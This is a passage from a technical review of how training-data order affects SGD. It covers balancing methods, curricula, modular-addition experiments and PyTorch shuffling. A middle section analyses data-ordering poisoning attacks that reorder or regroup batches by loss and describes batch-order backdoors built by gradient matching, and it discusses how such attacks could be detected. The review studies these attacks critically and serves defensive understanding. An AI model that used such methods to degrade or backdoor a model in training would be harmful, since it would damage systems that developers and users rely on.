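1. Compute the gradient as usual and subtract the previous epoch's average gradient.
2. Add this deviation to a running sum or subtract it, whichever leaves the sum shorter.
3. If step 2 added it, give the example the next free place at the front of the next epoch's order. If step 2 subtracted it, give the example the next free place at the back.
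4. Update the weights as usual.

To see why this helps, let P be the total of the deviations sent to the front so far and N the total sent to the back. P + N is the partial sum in the old order, and P − N is the running sum that step 2 keeps short. P is half the sum of these two sums, so it is no longer than the average of their lengths, and the same holds for N. Because all the deviations add up to zero, every partial sum in the new order equals some earlier value of P or of −N. The new order is better than the old one if the running sum stays shorter than the old partial sums.

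This small example uses six gradients, each a single number that stays the same in every epoch. Ties in step 2 count as subtraction.

| Epoch | Order | Deviations from the average | Partial sums | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a b c d e f | 2, 1, 2, −1, −2, −2 | 2, 3, 5, 4, 2, 0 | 5 |
| 2 | b c d f e a | 1, 2, −1, −2, −2, 2 | 1, 3, 2, 0, −2, 0 | 3 |
| 3 | c d e a f b | 2, −1, −2, 2, −2, 1 | 2, 1, −1, 1, −1, 0 | 2 |

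In real training the gradients change as the weights move, so GraB always works with slightly outdated gradients. In return, it needs only three extra vectors the size of the model: the running sum, the old average and the new average.

Lu and colleagues tested GraB on a linear digit classifier, a small image network on CIFAR-10, a small language model and the fine-tuning of a very small BERT. Training and validation loss generally fell faster than under random reshuffling, even though GraB used settings tuned for reshuffling. Greedy ordering did about as well per epoch but used far more memory, and it ran out of memory on BERT. Training with a single shuffle did worst on every task.

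They also took the order from the last epoch of a GraB run and used it as a fixed order for a new run. This worked about as well as GraB itself on the linear classifier, which has a convex loss, but not on CIFAR-10. A good order depends on the gradients near the solution that training is approaching, and a new run of a neural network may approach a different solution. So GraB doesn't find an order that is good for the dataset in general.

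The proven advantage is harder to interpret. For smooth non-convex losses, *n* examples and *K* epochs, the bounds on the average squared gradient are, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

random reshuffling: 1/(n^(1/3) K^(2/3)) + 1/K

GraB: 1/(nK)^(2/3) + 1/K

The two bounds differ only in their first terms. With 3,125 small batches and 50 epochs, the first term is about 0.005 for reshuffling and 0.0003 for GraB, but both bounds also contain a larger term, 1/K, which is 0.02. Reshuffling's first term exceeds 1/K only when there are more epochs than examples. The proof also relies on a randomised rule for choosing the signs, while the experiments used the simpler rule in step 2. The theory explains why balancing should help, but the evidence that it helps in realistic training comes from the experiments.

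### When no order beats a random one

*Permutation-Based SGD* (Rajput, Lee and Papailiopoulos, 2021) studies how much GraB or any other method of choosing an order could gain, even with unlimited computing power to find the best permutation for every epoch. For strongly convex losses and a constant step size, the improvement ranges from exponential to none.

The exponential improvement occurs in models with one weight, such as the toy model from earlier sections. With η = 0.1, neither repeating one order nor reshuffling at random makes the weight settle at the minimum, 1.5. But someone who knows the minimum can plan the orders backwards from it. To finish at 1.5, the last epoch can be B then A, starting from 1.524. To reach 1.524, the epoch before can be A then B, starting from 1.466, and so on back to the first epoch. This produces a list of orders and an ideal starting weight. A run that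 starts elsewhere but follows the same list gets 37 per cent closer to the ideal run in every epoch, so a run that starts from 1 ends within 0.01 of the minimum after ten epochs.

Rajput and colleagues prove that such a list exists for any one-weight problem in which every example's loss is convex and the curvature changes smoothly. Constructing the list requires knowing the answer in advance, so the proof doesn't provide a way to find good orders. Rajput and colleagues also point out that ordinary full-batch gradient descent converges even faster.

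With two weights, the planning can fail. In one of their examples, the losses are ½*x*² − *x* + *y* and ½*y*² − *y* + *x*, and their average has its minimum at (0, 0). An epoch with step size η changes *x* + *y* to (1 − η)(*x* + *y*) + η² in either order. The sum therefore settles at η instead of 0, whatever the sequence of orders. A smaller η brings the final point closer to the minimum but slows training. The general theorem extends this to problems with more examples and more weights, where the squared error under any order can shrink no faster than 1/(n³K²).

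Even with one weight, the exponential gain can disappear if one example's loss curves downwards. Rajput and colleagues construct such a problem with two examples, in which no order converges faster than 1/K², the rate that random orders achieve. Individual batch losses in a neural network can also curve downwards, so this case is more relevant there, although it is a worst case.

This result is compatible with the theory behind GraB because the two concern different variables. Rajput and colleagues call random orders optimal only in how the error depends on the number of epochs, *K*, and they say that a better dependence on the number of examples, *n*, remains possible. GraB improves the dependence on *n* and leaves the power of *K* unchanged. Under a condition that strongly convex losses satisfy, the bound for the excess loss is about 1/(*nK*²) with random reshuffling and 1/(*n*²*K*²) with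 GraB.

They also propose FlipFlop, an improvement that needs little extra computation. It is the mirror schedule that Smith and colleagues described, in which every second epoch reverses the order of the one before. For quadratic losses, it reduces the error of a single shuffle from 1/(nK²) to 1/(n²K²) + 1/(nK⁴), up to logarithmic factors. In the GraB experiments, however, FlipFlop did about as well as random reshuffling, so an advantage proven for quadratics may not appear in a neural network.

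### From easy to hard

A curriculum orders examples by difficulty, usually with the easy ones first, by analogy with teaching people. Unlike GraB, it is meant to produce a better model as well as speed up training. Individual studies had reported gains from curricula and from the reverse order. Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to find out when either order helps.

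Wu and colleagues built their curricula from a difficulty score and a pacing function. The score ranks images mainly by how consistently networks classify them correctly without having trained on them. The pacing function sets how much of the ranked list is available at each point in training. For example, the network might start with the easiest fifth and receive the full set later. They tried 180 pacing functions, each with the easy images first, the hard images first, or the images in random order. The random order is an important control because the training set grows in the same way, but regardless of difficulty.

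The best of 180 schedules will look good partly by luck. To allow for this, the researchers averaged 540 ordinary training runs in groups of three and compared the best curriculum with the best of those 180 averages. On CIFAR-10 and its 100-class version, CIFAR-100, no ordering gave a statistically significant improvement. Training sets that grew in random order did as well as curricula or better.

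The curricula did help when the training budget was short or some labels were incorrect. Ordinary runs lasted 35,200 updates, or 100 epochs. On CIFAR-100, easy-first training had a clear advantage when the budget was 1,760 or 352 updates, about five epochs or one. It also helped when Wu and colleagues deliberately added incorrect labels, possibly because mislabelled images tend to look difficult, so an easy-first schedule uses them less. Hard-first training did not help in either case.

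That explanation depends on these curricula changing how often the network sees each image, as well as when. For example, a schedule might use only the easiest fifth of the data for the first 80 per cent of training and all of the data after that. Over 100 epochs' worth of updates, the network would see each easy image about 420 times and every other image about 20 times, compared with 100 times each in ordinary training. This is the repetition operation from the first section, whereas pure reordering would keep the counts equal. Even such lopsided schedules brought no significant benefit in full-length training. But the gains in short training may come from using most of a small number of updates on easier images, and a curriculum that shows every image once might not reproduce them.

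Networks also tend to learn examples in an order of their own. Wu and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 under 142 combinations of architecture and training method, and recorded when each network began to classify each image correctly for the rest of training. The orders were broadly similar, especially among related architectures. Training on easy images first left the order largely unchanged. Training on hard images first made networks learn those images sooner, but their final accuracy was about the same.

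### Language models and the order of stages

Language models usually read most of their training text only once, which resembles the short-budget condition more than the 100-epoch one. Wu and colleagues therefore meant their short runs to imitate large-scale training. They also describe curricula as standard practice for large text models, citing two early examples, GPT-3 and T5. But the practice they cite is uneven mixing, in which some sources of text appear more often than their size would suggest, and this doesn't by itself determine when in training each source appears.

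A cleaner test keeps the examples and the training budget fixed and changes only the order. *What Makes a Good Curriculum?* (2025) does this for language models fine-tuned on mathematics, comparing random, easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy orders under five families of difficulty measures. A single easy-to-hard condition would be hard to interpret, because a problem can be difficult in itself or difficult for the model being trained.

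Most language models are also trained in stages, in an order chosen by developers. A model typically trains first on a broad collection of text and then on smaller, more selective sets, such as examples of how to follow instructions. Shuffling applies only within each stage, so the spread between shuffle seeds doesn't measure the effect of swapping two stages. If 100 of the 1,000 documents in a training set are instructions, shuffling the whole set has a probability of less than one in 10¹³⁹ of putting all 100 at the end. An experimenter who only changes seeds will therefore never see the staged order or anything close to it.

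A stage boundary also involves more than a change of data. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis point out that the new stage starts from the old weights, and that the optimiser's stored averages may carry over or start from zero. Some methods also add a penalty for moving away from the old weights. Researchers who swap two stages without reporting these choices can mistake an effect of the optimiser for an effect of the data. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis suggest copying the model at the boundary and changing one thing at a time for the first one to five epochs of the new stage. A stage's place in the learning-rate schedule also matters, since a final stage often trains at the lowest rates.

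Comparisons of stage orders tend to be small because each order requires a full training run. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) fine-tuned a language model in five steps to write designs for neural networks, and compared a planned sequence of the steps with a random one. At three of the five steps, the random sequence matched or exceeded the planned sequence's best score. Its results varied more from epoch to epoch, and in one epoch none of the model's 15 designs worked. The comparison included only one random sequence, so the greater variation might be typical of random sequences or peculiar to that one.

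### Learning addition from a repeated order

The most dramatic claim for a chosen order comes from LeDoux, who trained four small Transformers to add two numbers modulo 9973 (the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 9973). The training set contained 300,000 of the roughly 99 million possible pairs, or 0.3 per cent, and the test set contained another million. The networks had the same starting weights, data and optimiser settings, and differed only in the order of the training examples.

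| Order | Test accuracy | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted by the first number's remainder after division by 99, the same every epoch | 99.5% | 487 |
| Single shuffle | 99.5% | 659 |
| Random reshuffling | 0.30% | 5,000 |
| Sorted by the answer, the same every epoch | 0.01% | 5,000 |

Guessing would be right 0.01 per cent of the time. The network trained with random reshuffling memorised its training pairs but hardly generalised. The network trained on pairs sorted by answer didn't even memorise them, so that order was harmful.

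The difference between the second and third rows is surprising because a single shuffle contains no deliberate structure, and the theory in earlier sections gives it no advantage over reshuffling. LeDoux explains the result with the order term. Its contributions keep pointing the same way and accumulate when the order is repeated, whereas reshuffling changes their direction every epoch, so they largely cancel. Sweeney's calculation of how order effects add up over a long run follows the same pattern. Accumulation alone wouldn't make the effect useful, and LeDoux attributes its usefulness to a special property of modular addition.

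Networks can solve this task by representing each number as a position on several circles, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles. A circle's frequency is the number of times the representation goes round as the numbers run from 0 to 9972. Many different sets of frequencies solve the task equally well, so the task is a good test of inductive bias. In the sorted run, frequency 101 was the strongest by epoch 3, and it was the strongest for all six seeds that LeDoux tried. The sorting rule predicts this frequency, since 9973/99 is close to 101. In short runs that used remainders after division by 50 and 150 instead, the strongest frequencies were 199 and 66, again as predicted. The order evidently influenced which solution the network built.

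*Same features, different encodings*, a 2025 conference abstract presented by Dmitry Manning-Coe, compares steady learning with grokking, in which a network generalises only long after it has memorised its training data. In three tasks, including modular addition, networks learned the same features either way, but the efficiency of the encoding differed by up to a factor of ten. The abstract doesn't mention data order, so it isn't evidence for or against LeDoux's result.

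LeDoux also claims that the sorted order eliminates the delay in grokking, but the reported accuracies still show a delay, though a far shorter one than under reshuffling. Training accuracy in the sorted run reached 90 per cent by about epoch 140, while test accuracy stayed below 5 per cent until about epoch 200.

### Sequence or batch composition?

LeDoux argues that the number 99 appears in no individual example and that the network must therefore have learned it from the sequence. But it does appear inside individual batches. The training set has about 30 pairs for each possible first number, so a batch of 256 sorted pairs contains only eight or nine different first numbers. Nearly all of them are 99 apart. On a circle of frequency 101, a step of 99 is almost exactly one full turn, so all the first numbers in a batch sit at nearly the same point of the circle. One batch, with no history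 at all, is therefore enough to single out that frequency. A randomly composed batch would contain about 253 different first numbers. (For the same reason, anyone who inspected the sorted batches would notice the pattern, although LeDoux describes the order as invisible to checks of this kind.)

The single shuffle has a weaker version of the same problem. It keeps the same division into batches throughout training, while reshuffling regroups the examples every epoch. LeDoux acknowledges treating the division into batches and their sequence as one object in the experiment. Keeping the single shuffle's batches but shuffling their order each epoch would separate the two. If that network still generalised, the repeated grouping would be the cause, and if it failed, the sequence would matter. The code is public, and LeDoux estimates that reproducing the main results takes less than 36 hours on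 one graphics processor.

The comparison also needs more runs. LeDoux trained the two successful orders with six seeds each but reshuffling with only one. All six single-shuffle runs and five of the six sorted runs generalised within 700 epochs, while the other sorted run stalled at 20 to 25 per cent. If the single shuffle and reshuffling were equally reliable and one of their seven runs was bound to fail, it would be the reshuffled run one time in seven. That calculation ignores how completely the reshuffled run failed, and earlier work on small primes also found that reshuffled training needs a much larger share of the possible pairs, about 25 to 35 per cent. The result is therefore plausible, but two more reshuffled runs would have made it much stronger. So would a search over other learning rates and weight decays, since LeDoux reports only one setting of each for the large problem.

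The advantage was modest when data were plentiful. For addition modulo 97 with 26.5 per cent of the pairs, the three orders other than sorting by answer all succeeded. LeDoux reports that fixed orders were about 20 per cent faster on one seed, and also gives averages over five seeds for three strengths of weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights that discourages memorisation).

| Weight decay | Sorted by remainder | Single shuffle | Random reshuffling |
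|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 230 epochs | 230 | 253 |
| 0.05 | 390 | 381 | 437 |
| 0.01 | 1,375 | 1,206 | 1,776 |

The single shuffle needed 9 per cent fewer epochs than reshuffling at the strongest weight decay and 32 per cent fewer at the weakest. The table doesn't show the spread between seeds, so the smaller differences may be noise.

Outside modular arithmetic, the evidence is against fixed orders. LeDoux suggests that any fixed order may help in modular arithmetic because every permutation of numbers on a circle contains some usable frequencies, but leaves open how far this extends to other tasks. The GraB experiments partly answer this. Shuffling once and reusing that order was the slowest method on all their image and text tasks. LeDoux cites GraB as support for consistent orders, but GraB changes its order every epoch, and versions of it with a fixed order did worse on CIFAR-10.

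### How much of the gradient depends on order?

LeDoux also reports that order accounts for about 85 per cent of the gradient in every run, including the reshuffled one. To measure this, LeDoux averages the batch gradients over an epoch, then returns to the weights at the start of that epoch, runs three freshly shuffled epochs from there and averages their gradients to get a reference direction. The part of the original gradient along the reference direction counts as content, and the part at right angles to it counts as order.

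The 85 per cent is a share of squared length, which exaggerates the larger part's share. In the reshuffled run, the order part was about 2.8 times as long as the content part. It therefore made up 89 per cent of the squared length but 74 per cent of the two lengths added together. The order part also includes anything else that differs between epochs, such as dropout, which was active in these runs.

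A second problem is that the reference is noisy, because it averages only three epochs. This probably makes the measured share of order too high, since an error in the reference direction usually reduces how much of the gradient lies along it. LeDoux argues instead that the measured share is a lower bound. Suppose that every shuffled epoch's gradient consists of a common part and an independent deviation of fixed length, all at right angles to each other. A measured share of 87 per cent, the figure for reshuffling, then corresponds to a true share of about 74 per cent, which is still most of the gradient.

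The claim that order carries "partially independent information" rests on a cosine of about 0.4 between the order part and the content part, but these parts are orthogonal by definition, so their cosine must be zero. The reported values fit the cosine between the whole gradient and the reference instead. For the sorted run this cosine is 0.41. Its square is 0.17, and subtracting that from 1 gives the 83 per cent reported for order. The cosine and the percentage therefore come from the same measurement, so neither is separate evidence for the other.

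A large order part doesn't imply a large effect on the finished model either. The order part was slightly larger under reshuffling, at 87 per cent, than under the two successful orders, at 83 and 84 per cent. As LeDoux recognises, the outcome depends on whether the contributions from successive epochs reinforce or cancel, and the percentage for a single epoch doesn't measure that.

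## Orders designed to damage a model

One of LeDoux's orders, sorting by the answer, stopped a network from learning modular addition. In 2021, Shumailov and colleagues set out to do similar damage to ordinary classifiers, and their paper is still the main experimental study of harmful orders. Its best-known figures combine the effect of order with other effects, and its extended results partly separate them.

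### What the attacker controls

The attacker in this study controls the data feed, which delivers batches to the training program, but doesn't alter any image, text or label. Shumailov and colleagues point out that a large project passes its data through storage managers, sampling code and other software that different parties may run. A white-box attacker can also compute the losses of the network under attack. A black-box attacker instead trains a smaller stand-in network on the same batches to estimate which examples have high losses on the real network.

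The attacker only records the data during the first epoch, then ranks it by loss and feeds it back in one of four orders: lowest to highest, highest to lowest, from both extremes inwards, or from the middle outwards. Reordering applies this ranking to whole batches, and regrouping to individual examples. The backdoor attacks described below use replacement instead.

In a blog post, *Manipulating a machine-learning method by feeding it doctored training data* (2023), the statistician Andrew Gelman argued that anyone who can change the order of the training data should be able to change the data as well, which makes the restriction to clean data less impressive. Commenters replied that someone might influence the order in which a program crawls web pages without being able to edit the pages. They added that altered data leaves evidence, because the owner can compare it with the original, whereas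 few people keep or check a record of the order. These replies justify studying order separately, but an attacker who can change both would have little reason to change only the order if that turned out to be much less effective.

### Accuracy after reordering and regrouping

The main experiments tested the attacks on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and on a small text classifier trained on AG News, a collection of news items labeled by topic. Each range below covers the four orders.

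| Test accuracy (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.5 | 75.6 | 90.9 |
| Reordering whole batches | 78.2–79.7 | 51.5–54.0 | 90.4–91.8 |
| Regrouping examples | 26.1–31.0 | 18.0–31.4 | 56.5–89.2 |

Each figure in the table comes from a single run, at the epoch with the best test loss. The table understates the damage from regrouping because, for the regrouped image classifiers, that was the first epoch, before the attack began. Their 26 to 31 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 comes from one epoch of ordinary training. In almost all later epochs they did no better than guessing, which gives 10 per cent.

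The training settings probably helped the attacker. On CIFAR-10 the network trained with Adam at a learning rate of 0.1, a hundred times the usual default, and with decay settings of 0.99 and 0.9 instead of 0.9 and 0.999. The lower second value makes Adam average squared gradients over fewer steps, and in the earlier two-gradient example, order changed Adam's total movement much more at 0.9 than at 0.999. Shumailov and colleagues also report that the attacks need a high enough learning rate.

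### How much of the reordering loss comes from order?

Reordering whole batches appears to lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 11 to 12 points. All four orders gave accuracies within 1.5 points of one another, even though the rising and falling orders are exact opposites. That would be surprising if the particular sequence caused the drop, so it suggests a cause that all four runs shared.

The most likely cause of the damage is the loss of fresh augmentation. An ordinary run flips and crops each photograph afresh in every epoch, but the attacker replays the batches recorded in the first epoch, so the network trains on the same 50,000 altered pictures again and again. A network trained this way should memorise its training set and do worse on new photographs. The reordered networks did both, with at least 99.4 per cent accuracy on the training data, compared with 95.5 per cent for the unattacked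 network. When Jordan removed augmentation from his own CIFAR-10 training, without any attack, mean accuracy fell by about 7 points. Reordering did essentially no harm on AG News, where there are no flips or crops.

In an extended appendix table, Shumailov and colleagues include runs that resampled the data every epoch instead of replaying it. In these runs, reordering usually lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by 0 to 2 points. They acknowledge that resampling also renews the augmentation, so these runs differ from the replayed ones in more than how the batches were drawn.

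The missing control is a run that replays the recorded batches, with frozen augmentation, in random order. If it also reached about 79 per cent accuracy, frozen augmentation and repeated batches would explain the headline drop and order would have contributed almost nothing, whereas 90 per cent would mean that order caused the drop. The result could also fall in between, because replaying the same batches in a similar order could let small order effects accumulate, and resampling would disrupt this. On the available evidence, order alone probably lowered the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by a couple of points at most. Even that is uncertain, because without repeated runs nobody can compare a drop of one or two points with the ordinary spread between random orders.

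### Why regrouping does more damage

Shumailov and colleagues explain their attacks with the order term from Smith and colleagues' expansion. An attacker wants a sequence of updates whose combined gradients and curvatures point away from the true gradient step. In their appendices, Shumailov and colleagues show that if all the loss gradients follow the same distribution, rearranging the data can increase the expected size of the order term. They attribute the increase to variation in the gradients between batches.

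Grouping similar examples together increases the variation between batches, because the differences between examples mostly no longer average out within each batch. With batches of 128, the standard deviation between batches can grow by a factor of up to √128, or about 11. Reordering existing batches only changes the sequence of averages that were already close together.

A model with one weight θ, trained on 12,800 examples, illustrates the effect. Half the examples have target 0 and half have target 2. Each has loss ½(θ − target)², so the average loss is lowest at θ = 1. With batches of 128, an epoch takes 100 updates. At a learning rate of η = 0.1, the weight at the end of an epoch depends on the order of the examples as follows.

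| Arrangement | Final weight |
|---|---|
| Random batches, random order | 1.00, standard deviation 0.02 |
| Random batches, sorted by average target | about 1.13 |
| Single-target batches, random order | 1.00, standard deviation 0.21 |
| Single-target batches, all the 0s first | 1.99 |

Every arrangement uses each example exactly once. Sorting the random batches moves the weight more than six standard deviations from its average over random orders, a shift that ordinary runs would almost never show. The error is still modest. Sorting single-target batches ruins the model, because the last updates all move the weight in the same direction.

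Shumailov and colleagues ranked examples by loss instead of gradient, because the order term takes a lot of computation and large errors usually produce large gradients. Two photographs with the same high loss can still have gradients that point in opposite directions. Grouping by class should align the gradients better, and in the one-epoch experiment below, single-class batches did the most damage. The AG News results fit the one-weight example in one respect. The only regrouped order that did little harm there, with a drop of 1.6 points against 25 to 34 for the others, worked from the extremes inwards, finishing each epoch on examples of middling difficulty.

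Image networks can also be vulnerable through batch normalisation, which the ResNets in these experiments normally contain. It rescales the signals inside the network using their mean and variance, taken from the current batch during training and from a running average over recent batches during testing. If an epoch ends with unusual batches, the running average can be badly wrong for an ordinary test set, and accuracy may collapse even if the weights are still reasonable. Errors in these stored averages could therefore explain some of the near-random accuracy.

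Batch normalisation can't explain all of the damage. Shumailov and colleagues found that regrouping also works against linear regression, which has no such layers. The AG News classifier, built from averaged word vectors and three plain layers, lost up to 34 points. No one has measured how much of the damage to the image networks batch normalisation caused, but recomputing the stored averages on random batches before each test would give an estimate without retraining.

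### An attack lasting one epoch

In another experiment, the attacker interfered only in epoch 10 of 100, and the other epochs used random orders. When each batch contained only one class, accuracy dropped sharply and the network took many epochs to recover. Reordering whole batches from lowest to highest loss was a milder intervention, but it still left test accuracy 3 points lower at epoch 100. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that one attacked epoch can degrade training for more than 90 epochs.

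Frozen augmentation is a much less plausible explanation here, since it would affect only one epoch in a hundred. The weakness is that the runs were not repeated. The error bars show variation between batches within a run, not how often two unattacked runs would differ by 3 points. In Jordan's experiments, such a gap would have been about 13 standard deviations of the difference between two runs. But he used a different recipe and a decaying learning rate, and the spread between runs could be much larger at the unusually high learning rate used with Adam here.

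*A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (2022) compares reordering with catastrophic forgetting, in which a network abruptly loses what it learned earlier while learning something new. Forgetting accounts for the initial drop but not for a deficit that remains after 90 ordinary epochs, during which the network could relearn everything. In Ganesh and colleagues' small networks, one shared epoch erased most of the earlier differences in fairness. Something in the larger image network would have to prevent a similar recovery.

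One such mechanism involves rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero whenever their input is negative. If a unit's input becomes negative for every example, the unit passes back no gradient and may never become active again. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to cause this by changing only the order of the training examples. They trained a fully connected network on the 60,000 handwritten training digits in MNIST and placed up to 100 chosen examples at the front of the order.

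| Examples chosen for the front | Accuracy after 1 epoch (%) | After 2 epochs | After 5 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.96 | 95.45 | 95.93 |
| 20 | 93.02 | 94.77 | 95.39 |
| 50 | 92.73 | 94.20 | 95.67 |
| 75 | 91.95 | 93.77 | 95.27 |
| 100 | 92.06 | 93.82 | 95.04 |

The largest final drop in accuracy is 0.89 points, and all the attacked networks kept learning. Each row is a single run, and the final drops don't rise steadily with the number of chosen examples, so the smaller ones may be noise. The results therefore show at most a small effect of order. They don't confirm the mechanism, because the evaluation measured accuracy and not how many units had died.

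In the same study, adding 200 artificial examples with one label, about 0.33 per cent of the training set, left most networks at 86 to 88 per cent after five epochs, even though the learner shuffled everything. This supports Gelman's point. Adding data was roughly ten times as damaging as choosing the order.

### Backdoors from unaltered images

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular pattern, the trigger, switches on. Attackers usually create one by putting the trigger on some training images and giving them the wrong label. Shumailov and colleagues noticed that an SGD update depends on a batch's gradient and not on which images produced it. If a batch of ordinary, correctly labelled images has nearly the same gradient as a batch of doctored ones, it moves the weights in nearly the same way. They tested this by training a VGG16 image network on CIFAR-10 for ten ordinary epochs,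 then giving it ten specially chosen batches.

| Share of triggered images given the attacker's label (%) | Batches of 32 | Batches of 64 | Batches of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random natural data | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Altered training data | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.7 |
| Flag-like trigger, with access to the model | 91 ± 13 | 77 ± 17 | 69 ± 21 |
| Flag-like trigger, without access | 56 ± 20 | 49 ± 23 | 68 ± 19 |
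| White-lines trigger, with access | 34 ± 7 | 25 ± 4 | 22 ± 4 |
| White-lines trigger, without access | 18 ± 4 | 17 ± 5 | 16 ± 4 |

The paper's introduction reports backdoor success rates of 91 ± 13 per cent with access to the model and 68 ± 19 per cent without it, compared with 99 per cent for altered data. These are the best results for each attacker and come from different batch sizes. Without access to the model, success was 35 points lower at a batch size of 32 and about one point lower at 128. The ± figures describe variation between target classes, not repeated runs, so some classes were much easier to attack than others. Success also depended heavily on the trigger, even though both triggers changed the image by the same amount. Accuracy on ordinary test images stayed close to normal, which would make a successful backdoor hard to notice.

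The paper calls this method a batch-order backdoor, but it replaces training examples rather than only reordering them. The attacker searches many possible batches for one with a useful gradient and adds it to training, so some examples appear more often than others.

An attacker who must use every example once can change only the order-dependent terms in an epoch of plain SGD, because the first-order sum is the same for every order. Choosing which examples appear removes this constraint, so the success of these backdoors doesn't show that permuting a fixed dataset could produce them.

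*Augmentation Backdoors* (2022) built on the original code and controlled the output of AugMix, an augmentation method that blends altered copies of an image, to find suitable gradients. With the same flag-like trigger and the same schedule of ten clean epochs followed by ten attacked batches, it beat the best earlier result by 5.2 per cent. Augmented copies give the attacker more gradients to choose from than the fixed images do. The result confirms that gradient matching works, but the attack has less to do with order and doesn't independently test the reordering results.

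*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) studies records that developers keep to prove that they trained a model. A forger could try to fake such a record by reordering the training data so that a new run ends at the victim's exact weights, but the paper found that this was unlikely to succeed. Forgery is harder than making a network worse or giving it one extra behaviour, because many different sets of weights would achieve either of those goals, while a forger has to match every weight.

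### Ten rich men and ten poor women

The most widely repeated example of a harmful order is not based on an experiment. Ross Anderson, a co-author, gave it in April 2021 when he described the work on Light Blue Touchpaper, the Cambridge security group's blog. He imagined an organisation that wants a secretly sexist credit-scoring system. It assembles financial data that represent the whole population, starts training on ten rich men and ten poor women, and relies on "initialisation bias" to make the model sexist. Cory Doctorow repeated the claim about early data in his newsletter Pluralistic. Schneier (2022) reposted the example in *Manipulating Machine-Learning Systems through the Order of the Training Data*, where a reader commented that they couldn't find anything comparable in the paper. The paper contains no credit data and measures no difference between men and women.

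In the example, an early association between sex and income could last if the network keeps its first rule because later training examples give it little reason to learn another. LeDoux similarly proposes that order has the most influence over a feature while the network is first forming it. Fine-tuned language models sometimes learn different rules, but no study has traced those differences to the first few training examples.

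Most of the direct evidence is against this. Twenty examples don't fill a batch of 32, so in ordinary mini-batch training they would influence a single update, along with 12 other examples. In the one-weight model above, each update removes a tenth of any initial displacement, and after 100 updates less than 0.01 per cent remains. In Ganesh and colleagues' income experiments, the last batches of an epoch largely determined the gap between groups, and the order designed to shift group accuracy had its special batches at the end. The nearest test of a short opening sequence is the 20-example row in the MNIST table, where accuracy after one epoch was no lower than normal and final accuracy was about half a percentage point lower in one run. However, those examples were chosen to disable units, and the experiment had no groups to compare.

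Another reader of Schneier's post worried that an ordinary shuffle might start with ten men by chance. That is common enough, but the full pattern is much rarer. If rich men, poor men, rich women and poor women are equally common, the first 20 people will all be either rich men or poor women in about one shuffle in a million. Researchers would therefore learn almost nothing about this order by comparing ordinary seeds, and would have to construct it to learn its effect. A small income dataset would be enough if they repeated each order with many starting weights and measured the results for each group separately at the end of training.

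### Detection, theory and language models

The stronger interventions are also easier to detect. In the discussion under Gelman's post, one commenter suggested watching accuracy from batch to batch and comparing simple statistics such as average brightness. Counting the labels in each batch would expose single-class batches. Counting how often each example appears would expose replacement, although an attacker who needs only a few batches might repeat too few examples to stand out. Reordering whole random batches passes both checks, so an observer would have to notice losses rising or falling too regularly over an epoch. Shumailov and colleagues emphasise that simple countermeasures are hard to deploy when every example appears once, but in the resampled CIFAR-10 results, the version that is hardest to detect also does little damage.

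Preventing the attacker from choosing the order is more reliable than looking for suspicious patterns. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) describes a protocol in which a developer proves to an outside verifier which data went into a model. The protocol derives the order from a seed that depends on the dataset, so the developer can't arrange the examples to suit the weights at each step. The dataset must be large enough that the developer can't try variations until a convenient order appears. The protocol is meant to catch a dishonest developer, but an honest one could use the same kind of check on a data feed that other people control. The next section discusses how much protection a seed gives.

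For some problems, an adversary who must use each example once per epoch can slow training but not prevent it from converging. *Sampling without Replacement Leads to Faster Rates in Finite-Sum Minimax Optimization* (2022) studies problems where one set of variables minimises a quantity while another maximises it, and obtains convergence rates for two standard algorithms even when an adversary chooses every permutation. It presents these rates as a justification of the slower training that Shumailov and colleagues observed. Training also converges under Safran and Shamir's worst-case fixed order, but much more slowly than under a random one. These guarantees require suitable losses and step sizes, and a large network trained with Adam at a learning rate of 0.1 does not obviously meet either condition.

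There are few published follow-ups to the 2021 results and even fewer independent replications. None of the later studies described here attacks a large language model by changing only the order of its training data. The original paper's main text experiment used the small AG News classifier, on which reordering failed and only regrouping worked. The paper also reports that gradient-matching attacks succeed on language tasks, but those attacks choose which examples to use.

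Pretraining a large language model looks less vulnerable to this attack than fine-tuning one on a small dataset for several epochs. The 2021 method records a full epoch before rearranging anything, but pretraining usually uses most of its text only once, so an attacker would have to see the data in advance or hold some of it back. Larger random batches would also be more alike, and a falling learning rate would weaken the effect of whatever the attacker placed last. A first experiment on fine-tuning could compare random orders, reordered batches and regrouped examples over the same number of epochs, sampling without replacement and using at least ten seeds for each.

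## What a pseudorandom shuffle guarantees, and how it can be subverted

An ordinary shuffle would almost never produce the most damaging orders in the previous section, but how much protection this gives depends on the software. The software computes the order from a seed, so it can produce only a tiny fraction of the possible orders, and anyone who knows the seed can work out the order in advance. The limited range of orders matters much less than who picks the seed and who controls the program that uses it.

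### From a seed to batches

In PyTorch, a widely used open-source library for training neural networks, the random sampler starts every epoch by drawing an integer from the program's main random number generator and using it to seed a new generator. The sampler uses the new generator to permute the training set, and the data loader cuts the result into batches.

The permutation comes from the Fisher–Yates shuffle. Supermodel's *randperm_cpu Class*, a web page about PyTorch's code, reproduces the relevant lines. For each place in the order, the program draws a random number, divides it by the number of examples it hasn't placed yet, and uses the remainder to choose one of them. A remainder of 0 picks the first unplaced example, 1 picks the next, and so on. The program then swaps the chosen example with the first unplaced one. The remainders 3, 2, 3, 2 and 1 shuffle the six photographs of the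 toy set as follows.

| Place in the order | Examples still in the list | Remainder | Example chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 2 3 4 5 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 3 1 5 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 2 5 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 5 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 2 | 1 | 2 |
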